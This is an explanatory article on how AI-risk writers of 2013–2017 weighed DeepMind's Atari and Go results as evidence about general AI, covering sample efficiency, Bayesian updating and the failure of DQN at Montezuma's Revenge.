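# Sceptical readings of deep reinforcement learning among AI-risk writers, 2013–2017

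## What had happened, and what were AI-risk writers being asked to believe?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In deep reinforcement learning, a many-layered neural network chooses the actions or estimates their value. Between 2013 and 2017 DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, used this method to build programs that learned to play old Atari video games from the screen image, and then others that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

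These results mattered a good deal in AI-risk circles, meaning the writers, forums and institutes concerned with dangers from advanced AI. Their main concern was general AI, a system about as able as a person at nearly all mental tasks. Some took the game results as a sign that general AI was nearer than they had thought, or that it could arrive abruptly. Others saw little or no reason to "update", their word for changing one's probability for a claim in light of new evidence. These sceptics rarely disputed the scores themselves, but they disagreed with the conclusions others drew from them.

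### Learning Atari from the screen

DeepMind named its Atari program the deep Q-network, or DQN. It builds on Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins devised in the late 1980s. The quantity Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward a program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. After every action the program corrects the estimate:

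$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and a′ is any action available there, so the "max" term is the estimate for the best next action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, scales each correction. The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which includes a reward the program has actually received.

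Suppose (with invented numbers) that the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimate of 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The better-informed figure is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. This is 2.6 above the old estimate, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 2.26. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the rewards to the actions that led to them, so a program can come to favour a move whose reward comes only much later.

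The simplest version keeps a table with a separate number for every situation and action, which is impractical for a video game because there are too many possible screens. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns on one screen to similar ones. The input was the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. The output was one estimate for each legal joystick action, of which there were 4 to 18 depending on the game. DQN usually took the action with the highest estimate, but to explore, it made all its moves at random at the start of training and one in ten later on. Nobody told it what a ball or an enemy was. The reward was the change in score, with every gain counted as +1 and every loss as −1.

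Combining neural networks with this kind of learning had a poor reputation at the time. Some twenty years earlier, the backgammon program TD-Gammon had reached superhuman strength through self-play, training on games against copies of itself. But similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. They also knew that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates might never settle. DeepMind's remedy was experience replay. DQN stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely when the team switched replay off.

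The 2013 test used one network design for all seven games, and the same settings except for a timing adjustment for Space Invaders. DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. The table gives average scores. Its last column converts them to the scale that DeepMind adopted in 2015, on which random play counts as 0% and the human as 100%. Each percentage is the program's margin over random play divided by the human's margin over random play.

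| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The mean of that last column is about 143%, although DQN lost to the human on four of the seven games. Averages like this are common in the literature, and a couple of very high scores can raise them substantially. The human scores are also modest, since each is the median after about two hours of practice on that game. Mnih and colleagues attribute the three weakest results to the long-term strategy those games require.

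In February 2015 the team published a larger test, covering 49 games, in *Nature* as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. DeepMind again used the same design and settings throughout, but trained a separate network for each game, so no single network could play all 49. DQN scored above 75% on the human scale in 29 games, this time measured against a professional games tester, and the paper treated that as comparable to human performance. It made almost no progress on a few others, including Montezuma's Revenge. Some games stayed hard for years. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a paper reporting success in 57 Atari games dates from 2020.

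### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can check every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a program that combined deep neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and spending most effort on the promising ones. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, a feat that, according to the paper, people had thought was at least a decade away.

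Stronger versions followed quickly. The last column of the table below gives each version's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result when they play each other.

| Date | Version | Opponent | Result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 (made public 27 January 2016) | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui | 5–0 | 3,144 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 | 3,739 |
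| 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 | 4,858 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world | 3–0 | 4,858 |
| Published 18 October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 | not listed |
| Published 18 October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, larger network, after 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 5,185 |

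The ratings come from a tournament among the programs that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran for *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, with five seconds of thinking time per move. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the formula for A's expected share of wins is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master. The exponent is therefore −327/400, or about −0.82. Ten to that power is about 0.15, so Zero's expected share of wins is 1/1.15, or 87%. Zero won 89 games in their hundred-game match, which allowed two hours a side instead of the five seconds a move used for the ratings. Only differences between ratings are meaningful on this scale, so a rating of 5,185 does not represent twice the skill of a rating of 2,592. The ratings also measure performance only at Go.

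AlphaGo Zero attracted the most argument in AI-risk circles because of how it learned. Earlier versions began by imitating human games, whereas Zero was given only the rules and learned through self-play, starting with random moves, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's public announcement. Zero also ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48.

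### Who was arguing

Much of the debate took place on blogs. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote Overcoming Bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a former contributor to that blog, founded the discussion forum LessWrong and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider readership. The Future of Life Institute, based near Boston, published essays and funded research. Katja Grace led AI Impacts, a project that gathered evidence about when general AI might arrive.

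Hanson was the most thorough sceptic of the group. He expected progress towards general AI to be slow and to draw on many separate contributions, and he thought that whole brain emulation, the running of a scanned human brain as software, would probably get there first. He and Yudkowsky had been arguing about abrupt AI progress since 2008, and the matches at Go gave them something new to argue about. LessWrong's page on the dispute lists Yudkowsky's 2017 post on AlphaGo Zero together with Hanson's reply, *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?*

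The mathematician Sarah Constantin, who wrote the blog Otium, accepted that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had brought real gains on particular tasks. But she doubted that the existing methods could lead to general AI without a major new idea.

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy and forecasting, was partly sceptical. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), which the Future of Life Institute published on the eve of the Lee Sedol match, he argued that readers should "at least slightly" lower their estimate of how sudden and significant AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui had been, given the hardware, data and expert labour behind it. But he also took the result as a sign that deep reinforcement learning would keep improving with more hardware and data. On Atari games, he found that programs had spent only a short time near human level, around 2014 and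 2015. By early 2016 the median score across games was well above 100% on the human scale, and the mean was around 600%.

He also said in advance how the results should change his view, which few others did. If AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he wrote, confidence in the scalability of deep reinforcement learning should rise further. If it lost, that might suggest that some parts of cognition were less open to the method. Reaching a comparable level through self-play alone should also count in the method's favour. AlphaGo won the match a week later and AlphaGo Zero achieved the self-play result the following year, so by his own standard he had reason to relax his partial scepticism of March 2016 by the end of 2017.

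Many of the best technical reasons for doubt came from outside AI-risk circles. For instance, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues compared how DQN and a person learn an Atari game, as part of an argument about how minds work. AI-risk writers could have used such work, but it would be a mistake to credit them with its arguments just because those arguments were available.

### Three claims that the games might support

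People who said that the games "mattered" for AI risk could mean at least three things by it:

- The timing claim: general AI is near, in the sense of years or a few decades.
- The takeoff claim: general AI will arrive by local takeoff, in which one small project's AI quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined. AI-risk writers called this "foom", which is not an acronym.
- The route claim: deep learning, perhaps in its reinforcement-learning form, is the method that will get there.

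Someone could easily accept one of these claims without the others. A person might think deep learning will lead to general AI but expect it to take a century. Another might expect a local takeoff that starts from an insight nobody has had yet, in which case Atari scores are irrelevant. A third might believe that general AI is near and that dozens of companies will reach it at about the same time.

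The participants were often defending different claims. Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* is about takeoff. It points out that one laboratory, with a simple design, had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and passed the best players in days, but it concedes that AlphaGo is not a general AI. Brundage's essay and Constantin's doubts mostly concern the route to general AI. DeepMind's own publications made more modest claims, and readers drew the larger conclusions themselves. The 2016 paper expressed hope for human-level performance in other domains that had seemed intractable, and the AlphaGo Zero announcement discussed applying similar techniques to "structured problems" such as protein folding.

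### When should a result change anyone's mind?

AI-risk writers had a shared standard for this question, Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not }H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not }H)}$$

H is a claim and E is a piece of evidence. P(H) is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not H) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the claim.

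In this example, someone gave the timing claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before the Lee Sedol match. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Chance of AlphaGo's win if general AI is near | Chance of the win if it is not near | Likelihood ratio | Probability that general AI is near, after the win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 20% |
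| 5% | 5% | 1 | 20% |

In the third row, the win was equally likely on both views, so the person's probability does not change. The fourth row is less intuitive. The win had only a one-in-twenty chance, but the person's probability still does not change, because the win was just as surprising on both views. Experts had thought such a victory was a decade away, which shows that they had misjudged Go. Their misjudgement is a reason to expect general AI sooner only if it was more likely in a world where general AI is close.

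Evidence can also favour a view that did not predict it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, but he still counted the result as evidence for his side of the dispute with Hanson. He could legitimately do both. If Yudkowsky's picture gave such rapid progress a 10% chance and Hanson's gave it 2% (invented figures again), the likelihood ratio is 5 in Yudkowsky's favour. Hanson had to show that his own picture made the result about as likely as Yudkowsky's did.

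Each sceptical argument about these programs is meant to show that the likelihood ratio for one of the three claims is close to 1. If AlphaGo's strength came largely from unusual spending on hardware and staff, then such a program would have appeared once somebody paid for it, whether general AI was ten years away or a hundred, and the win is weak evidence about timing. If, as Hanson replied to Yudkowsky, certain narrow tasks can be solved with a single powerful tool even in a world where general intelligence needs a great many, then a runaway success at Go is poor evidence for local takeoff. And if DQN needed enormously more practice than a person to reach the same score, that score supports the route claim less than it seems to.

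An argument of this kind, even if completely correct, does not make general AI any less likely than it seemed before. Someone who already thought it near on other grounds could accept every sceptical point about Atari and Go and stay just as worried. Weak evidence can also accumulate. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 6.2, enough to move the person in the table from 20% to 61%. DQN and the successive AlphaGos were far from independent, since one company produced them all with related methods, but a reader who dismissed each result as nearly uninformative could still end up ignoring a good deal of evidence.

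## Did it matter that the programs needed far more practice than people?

DQN and AlphaGo practised far more than any person could. Researchers speak here of sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and by that measure both programs were poor. The argument from this fact to scepticism about general AI runs roughly as follows:

1. People pick up a video game in minutes or hours, and a Go professional plays only tens of thousands of games in a lifetime.
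2. DQN needed weeks of non-stop play for each Atari game, and AlphaGo needed tens of millions of games of Go.
3. Outside games and simulations, nobody can supply experience on that scale. Robots are slow and they break, and a doctor cannot treat the same patient a million times.
4. So deep reinforcement learning will not carry over from games to most of what people do, and its success at games is weak evidence that it leads to general AI.

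This argument challenges the route claim, and it depends on an unstated assumption that the amount of practice required will stay high. Someone who expects better algorithms to reduce that amount, or programs to reuse what they learned elsewhere, can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

### Counting the hours and the games

For the 2015 Atari test, DeepMind trained DQN on 200 million frames of each game. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, which gives

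$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000 \text{ frames}}{60 \text{ frames per second} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds per hour}} \approx 926 \text{ hours}$$

or between 38 and 39 days without a break. The professional tester who set the human scores had about two hours of practice on each game, so DQN had roughly 460 times as much. It also went back over each frame about eight more times on average, through experience replay.

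*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used the game Frostbite as a case study of this comparison. The four researchers were cognitive scientists at New York University, MIT and Harvard, outside AI-risk circles, and they were studying how human learning works rather than when general AI might arrive. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside it before time runs out. The table compares the paper's figures for several versions of DQN with the scores that two of the four, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, got when they played. The percentages are shares of the professional tester's average of 4,335 points, so random play does not count as zero.

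| Player | Experience of Frostbite | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | 1.5% |
| Original DQN (2015) | 924 hours | under 10% |
| DQN with improved replay | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| DQN with improved replay | 116 hours | 19% |
| DQN with improved replay | 231 hours | 46% |
| DQN with improved replay | 924 hours | 83% |
| DQN with improved replay and network | 924 hours | 96% |
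| Ullman | about 5 minutes | 81% |
| Ullman | about 15 minutes | 180% |
| Tenenbaum | about 5 minutes | 94% |
| Tenenbaum | at most 20 minutes | 155% |

The human rows are informal measurements. Each comes from a single session by a scientist with a stake in the result, who had first watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, whereas the tester's figure is an average over 30 sessions. Frostbite was also one of DQN's worst games, so the gap is larger there than in most of the 49 games. But these caveats don't easily explain why the improved DQN still played barely better than random after two hours, when ordinary novices grasp the basics of Frostbite within a few minutes.

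The sum for Go comes out worse. AlphaGo first studied 28.4 million positions from 160,000 human games, and then played 30 million games against itself. DeepMind repeated the self-play stage several times before the match with Lee Sedol, which brought the total to 100 million games or more. Lake and colleagues guess that Lee had played about 50,000 games in his life. The ratio is therefore at least 2,000 to 1. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, did a similar sum for AlphaZero, the successor program that also learned chess. It trained on 21 million games, and a professional who played five games a day would need 11,500 years to match that. (At the same rate, Lee's 50,000 games would take about 27 years, so the two estimates of a human career fit together.)

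### Who used the argument?

Few AI-risk writers seem to have made this argument between 2013 and 2017, although the evidence was easy to find. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), by DeepMind's own researchers, calls deep reinforcement learning "very data inefficient" and reports that it needed hundreds of hours of practice on Atari games.

Constantin came close to raising this issue in *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), where she argued that progress in games followed the growth of data and computing power, or "you get out what you put in". But she was explaining what drove the improvement, and did not compare a program's practice with a person's. A critic could accept her trend lines without thinking that the programs learned slowly.

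Brundage's caution about AlphaGo's data concerned its dependence on records of human games rather than the number of games it needed. Self-play would remove that dependence, but the programs look worst on the number of games played when they learn by self-play. He even listed speed of learning among the reasons to be impressed, because neural networks could master such tasks "in a human-relevant amount of time", by which he meant elapsed time rather than experience of the game.

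AI Impacts showed an interest in this through a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when a program would win at Go after playing only about as many games as a human does. However, it was mainly Lake's group and reinforcement-learning researchers themselves who gave the programs' need for more practice as a reason not to change one's mind about DQN or AlphaGo.

### People do not start from nothing

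One objection is that the comparison is unfair. An adult who sits down to play Frostbite has a brain shaped by evolution and has spent decades learning about objects, falling, danger and other games, while DQN started from random numbers. A reviewer of an early draft raised this with Lake and colleagues, who agreed and replied that it restated their own point. People learn quickly because they never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn as they do must get a comparable head start from somewhere.

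A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues gives some idea of how much prior knowledge helps people learn a game. They removed the cues that people rely on from a simple platform game, for instance by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. When the main cues were masked together, people took more than twenty minutes to finish, up from under two. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, uses this result to argue that most of the difference between people and programs comes from what people already know, rather than from a better learning method in the brain. The post compares learning to drive in thirty hours to a final adjustment after two decades of general training.

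In one early attempt, a program with experience of similar tasks learned faster but still needed far more practice than people. The program, Actor-Mimic, first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, at about 18.5 hours of play per game. On new games it needed one or two million frames to reach scores that took a DQN trained from scratch four or five million. Two million frames is about nine hours of play, and Lake and colleagues found, again informally, that people reached those scores in minutes. They suspected that more of the same training would not be enough, and that a network might never build the right kind of knowledge from scratch, however much data it had.

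Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, makes a similar point in the comments on the 2026 post. He says that no known general-purpose learning algorithm would be able to drive after the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by thirty hours at the wheel, so something is missing even when the comparison is fair. The post's author thinks there is about a 60% chance that a hugely enlarged version of existing game-playing methods could learn to drive with some two years of varied driving experience. Nobody has run either experiment. Prior knowledge explains the gap, but a program without it still needs the 926 hours, which is enough for the sceptical argument of 2016.

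### Cheap practice, and three days against centuries

A second reply is that the amount of practice hardly matters if it takes very little time. DQN took nine and a half days to get through its 38 days of play, and later programs went much faster. By late 2019 MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game, could process 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play, in 12 hours. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) reports these figures, and also that the largest projects had increased the number of frames they used per game 450-fold in about five years, to 90 billion, or over 47 years of continuous play.

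Quick, cheap practice is an answer to the second premise of the argument but not the third. It requires a fast and accurate simulator, and Dorner studied sample efficiency because most economically useful tasks have none. Practice on real machines takes time and money, and an untrained program can damage them.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, pointed out in 2017 that people had needed centuries to learn to play Go and AlphaGo Zero had passed them in three days, though he granted that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play". He predicted that the next defence would be that the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that thinks fast enough to surpass centuries of human study. He proposed writing that assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

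Lake and colleagues count games and compare a program with one man, while Yudkowsky counts days and compares it with the whole human tradition. According to DeepMind's paper on the program, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 4.9 million games. That is about 98 careers of Lee Sedol's length, and Go has had many more than 98 professionals. So AlphaGo Zero used fewer games than the tradition as a whole. It used far more than a single player, but that player had learned from the tradition.

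Whether calendar time or the amount of practice matters more depends on the claim. Local takeoff concerns how fast a project can move by the calendar, so three days of training is alarming if the task can run inside a computer. The route claim concerns whether the method works when experience is scarce, and a fast machine does not help a program that must wait for the world to respond. Yudkowsky's point therefore does not refute the sample-efficiency argument, but it shows that the argument offers little reassurance about tasks that can be simulated.

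### From 926 hours to two

The unstated assumption that programs would keep needing so much practice has held up worst. Dorner used published learning curves to estimate how many frames each new program needed to reach DQN's median score across 57 Atari games. That number halved about every 11 months. With other programs' scores as the target, it halved every 10 to 18 months.

Cutting 926 hours to about two means a reduction by a factor of nearly 500, or nine halvings. At 11 months per halving, that would take a little over eight years, from DQN's publication in February 2015 to 2023. Dorner distrusted extrapolations like this because progress on Atari had nearly stopped in 2016, the data came from other people's graphs, and the same reasoning applied to a simulated walking task implied that a program would soon learn it from a single sample.

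Part of the early gap also arose because researchers had not been trying to minimise practice, so DQN's 926 hours did not show the least that such a method needed. Game frames were easy to generate, which gave researchers little reason to use fewer. Rainbow, a 2017 descendant of DQN, became more than ten times as sample-efficient on a smaller set of games after researchers adjusted its settings, mainly so that it learned more often from frames it had already stored.

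In the event, Ye and colleagues got there in 2021 with EfficientZero. They used a benchmark called Atari 100k, which gives a program 400,000 frames of each of 26 games, or 1.85 hours of play. EfficientZero is a modified MuZero, with three main changes:

- MuZero's model of the game had learned only from rewards, estimated values and chosen moves. EfficientZero also compares the situation it predicted with the one that follows. A reward is a single number and a situation is hundreds, so every frame teaches it more.
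- It predicts the total reward over the next few steps, and not the exact step on which each reward will come. In Pong it is easy to see that a motionless bat will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will go.
- It recalculates the value of old experience with its current model, because the moves in that experience came from an earlier and weaker version of itself.

The next table compares the results on the human scale. SimPLe was an earlier program built for the two-hour limit, and EfficientZero V2 is a 2024 successor.

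| Program | Play per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 926 hours | 220% | 96% |
| SimPLe | 1.85 hours | not given | 14% |
| EfficientZero | 1.85 hours | 194% | 109% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 1.85 hours | 243% | 129% |

Within seven years of DQN's *Nature* paper, a program starting from scratch matched its typical score with one five-hundredth of the experience. This is strong evidence against treating the 2015 figure as a permanent feature of deep reinforcement learning. However, the 26 games leave out some of the hardest, including Montezuma's Revenge, and even the newer programs do badly on some games where rewards are rare. EfficientZero also learned each game separately, but *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110.4% of the human score with a single model for all 26 games.

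*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) still calls human-like data efficiency in general systems "a central challenge". Kim's single model of the 26 games used two hours of recorded play from each, but the recordings came from an expert program that had trained on hundreds of millions of interactions.

Reducing the amount of play also increases the computation needed. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), three recent programs needed 17, 27 and 75 hours on the same graphics card to learn Breakout from 1.85 hours of play each. They spent much of that time on imagined practice inside their own models of the game. Byrnes objects to leaving out such practice when comparing machines with people. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the other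 40 million or so in its head, he says, the 40 million would still be an important fact about it. He is right that this shows a difference between brains and programs. But the third premise was about a shortage of real experience, and imagined games are a good substitute for that purpose.

### Learning while the game keeps running

John Carmack, the programmer behind Doom and Quake, now runs an AI company that works on Atari, and he has tested these programs under harder conditions. In *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), he gives both sides of the old argument. Learning a game through a month of nonstop play is unimpressive compared with a graduate student who learns it in about an hour, but rather impressive for "a baby opening its eyes just after birth".

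Carmack objects that the benchmark behind the two-hour results runs Atari like a board game. The emulator waits while the program computes its next move, then carries it out at once. In a real game the action continues, and he found some of the new data-efficient programs orders of magnitude too slow to keep up. Many also failed when he delayed the effect of their actions, as any physical joystick does, because their models assumed an immediate response. (People themselves have a delay of over 160 milliseconds.) Older methods in the DQN style did better. His team built a physical version of the test, with a camera pointed at the screen, motors on the joystick and a laptop that learned as it played.

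He also found little sign that programs accumulate experience as people do. A program still "plays like an idiot" when it starts a new game, even after weeks on dozens of others, which should have helped it learn faster. When it returns to a game it had mastered, after a long spell on others, it starts out playing almost at random, though it relearns the game faster than it first learned it. This is the more serious part of the 2016 argument that still stands, because a program that starts afresh on each task must repeat its practice every time, even if that practice now takes only two hours.

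In the same notes, Carmack wondered whether a large language model, trained on a vast amount of text, could learn to play well in an environment it had never seen. He thought even a very inefficient success would be important. *Tycho* (2026) provided an answer a year later. It reports results for language-model agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that compares the number of actions a program takes with a human baseline. One version used 57.2% as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it completed. Another completed four more levels but was less efficient. The action count doesn't measure whether an agent can keep up in real time, which was the problem Carmack had raised.

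Lake and colleagues had said that fast learning requires a rich starting point, and these agents support this. They had been more doubtful that conventional networks could acquire one just from more data and computing power, and the evidence has since gone against that view. Networks do need far more data than people to get there. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments. But people had already written most of that text for other reasons, so the developers did not need a robot or a patient to supply the data.

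## What did failure at Montezuma's Revenge show?

DQN improved slowly with practice at Frostbite but did not improve at all at Montezuma's Revenge. In the 2015 *Nature* test, it averaged 0 points at Montezuma's Revenge after the usual 38 days of play, the same as random play, while the professional tester averaged 4,367. Its next-worst games on the human scale were Private Eye (2%), Gravitar (5%), Frostbite (6%) and Asteroids (7%). The zero suggests that the program lacked some ability the game requires, which is a stronger conclusion than slow learning would support.

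The player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid whose first level has 24 rooms. The explorer starts on a platform near the top of the first room, with a key in plain view. To reach it, the player must:

1. climb down the ladder in the middle of the room;
2. jump to a hanging rope, and from there to a ledge on the right;
3. climb down the right-hand ladder to the floor;
4. run left and jump over a rolling skull;
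5. climb the left-hand ladder and jump to the key.

Collecting the key earns 100 points, the first reward in the game. The explorer must then climb back up and open a locked door for another 300. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a newer program in this one room, lists no other rewards there. The explorer loses a life by touching the skull or falling too far, but loses no points, so the score doesn't reflect these mistakes. Researchers call this a sparse reward, meaning one that comes only after a long run of correct actions.

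### Why random moves rarely reach the key

DQN usually takes the action it rates best and sometimes takes a random one. This rule is called epsilon-greedy, after ε (epsilon), the probability of a random choice. It works well enough in Breakout, because random movements sometimes hit the ball and score points that Q-learning can build on. In Montezuma's Revenge the program has no reward to learn from, so its "best" action depends on the network's arbitrary starting values.

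The table shows the chance of completing a hypothetical chain of 12 choices, where only one of 18 joystick actions is right each time.

| How the program chooses | Chance of the right action at each step | Chance of completing all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | 1/18 | 1 in 1.2 quadrillion |
| ε = 0.1, and it prefers a wrong action at every step | 1/180 | 1 in 10²⁷ |
| ε = 0.1, and it prefers the right action at every step | 0.906 | 30% |

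DQN made one choice every four frames, so its 200 million frames allowed 50 million choices, or about 4.2 million attempts at such a chain. If it had chosen entirely at random, it would have had about one chance in 280 million of succeeding even once in all those attempts. A program that already knows the route completes it 30% of the time despite its random moves, so nearly all the difficulty is in succeeding the first time.

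The real game is easier than this, because several joystick actions have the same effect and the timing allows some slack. HyperAI's leaderboard *atari games on atari 2600 montezumas revenge* lists one variant of Q-learning with an average of 0.42 points, which would mean finding the key about once in 240 games, still too rarely to learn much from it. DeepMind researchers later gave the same diagnosis. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) wrote that methods like epsilon-greedy take prohibitively long when rewards are absent, because they rely on undirected random choices to find anything new.

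### The inference sceptics could draw

A person who sees a key, a ladder and a locked door has a fair idea of what to do before making a move. They make reaching the ladder a goal, although it scores no points. DQN had no prior knowledge of such objects and no explicit sub-goals. A sceptic could conclude that deep reinforcement learning produces programs that react but cannot plan, and that general AI must therefore come from a different approach.

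Few people in AI-risk circles seem to have used Montezuma's Revenge to argue for scepticism about deep reinforcement learning. Lake and colleagues, outside those circles, had made a similar point about sub-goals using Frostbite. The closest example from within those circles is a question in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, which Grace (2020) quotes in full in *Atari early*. AI Impacts asked when a program would outplay professional testers on all Atari games, including ones like Frostbite that "require planning to achieve sub-goals", and cited Lake's paper. The wording repeated the sceptical description of the problem but included no conclusion about general AI.

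Brundage read the Atari record more optimistically. In March 2016 he wrote that only a few games still lacked human-level play, and that superhuman play had usually followed soon after human-level play in the others. His account of the trend was fair, but it gave no reason to think the remaining games would follow it. Puigdomènech and colleagues found little change on the hardest 5% of games between 2012 and 2019, although average scores had risen a great deal. MuZero had the best average of the four programs they compared, yet its score at the fifth percentile was 0.03% of the human level.

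As Grace explains, fifty of the games in the benchmark were drawn at random from 123 candidates. They were not chosen for being hard for neural networks, so a few failures among them could point to a whole class of tasks that the method did not handle.

A score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence about planning. A program that could never form sub-goals would score zero, and so would one that was able to learn the whole route but explored by random moves and never touched the key. The score is therefore about equally likely under either explanation.

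Q-learning doesn't rule out such a route either. Once the program has found the key, value spreads back along the actions that led there. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 choices away keeps 37% of its value. The game also displays the key while the explorer carries it, so a network can give high values to moves towards the key before the explorer picks it up and to moves towards the door afterwards. The program would then appear to pursue sub-goals without having an explicit plan.

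### A bonus for new screens

In April 2016 Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues, including Joshua Tenenbaum of Lake's group, supplied sub-goals, the remedy that the sceptical reading suggests. One part of their program chose an object in the first room, such as a ladder or the key, and another part learned to reach it. The program learned to fetch the key, but its designers had already picked out the objects.

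Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, published a different remedy that June. Their program received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, on top of any points from the game:

$$R^+(x,a) = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat{N}(x) + 0.01}}$$

Here x is the screen, a is the action and N̂(x) is the estimated number of times the program has seen that screen. A new screen earns 0.5, a screen seen four times about 0.025, and one seen a hundred times 0.005. For comparison, DQN counted the key as +1.

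Simple counting would not work, because two screens are almost never identical and nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Call that probability ρ before the program sees screen x, and ρ′ after the model has learned from seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), where n̂ is the total number of screens counted. Solving the two equations gives the "pseudo-count":

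$$\hat{N}(x) = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If the probability rises from 2% to 2.49%, for example, the pseudo-count is about 4. If it rises from 0.01% to 1%, the pseudo-count is about 0.01, so the screen counts as new.

The team first tested the idea on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with further crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but they correctly ranked the starting position (about 140,000 visits) above the far side (1,285 visits).

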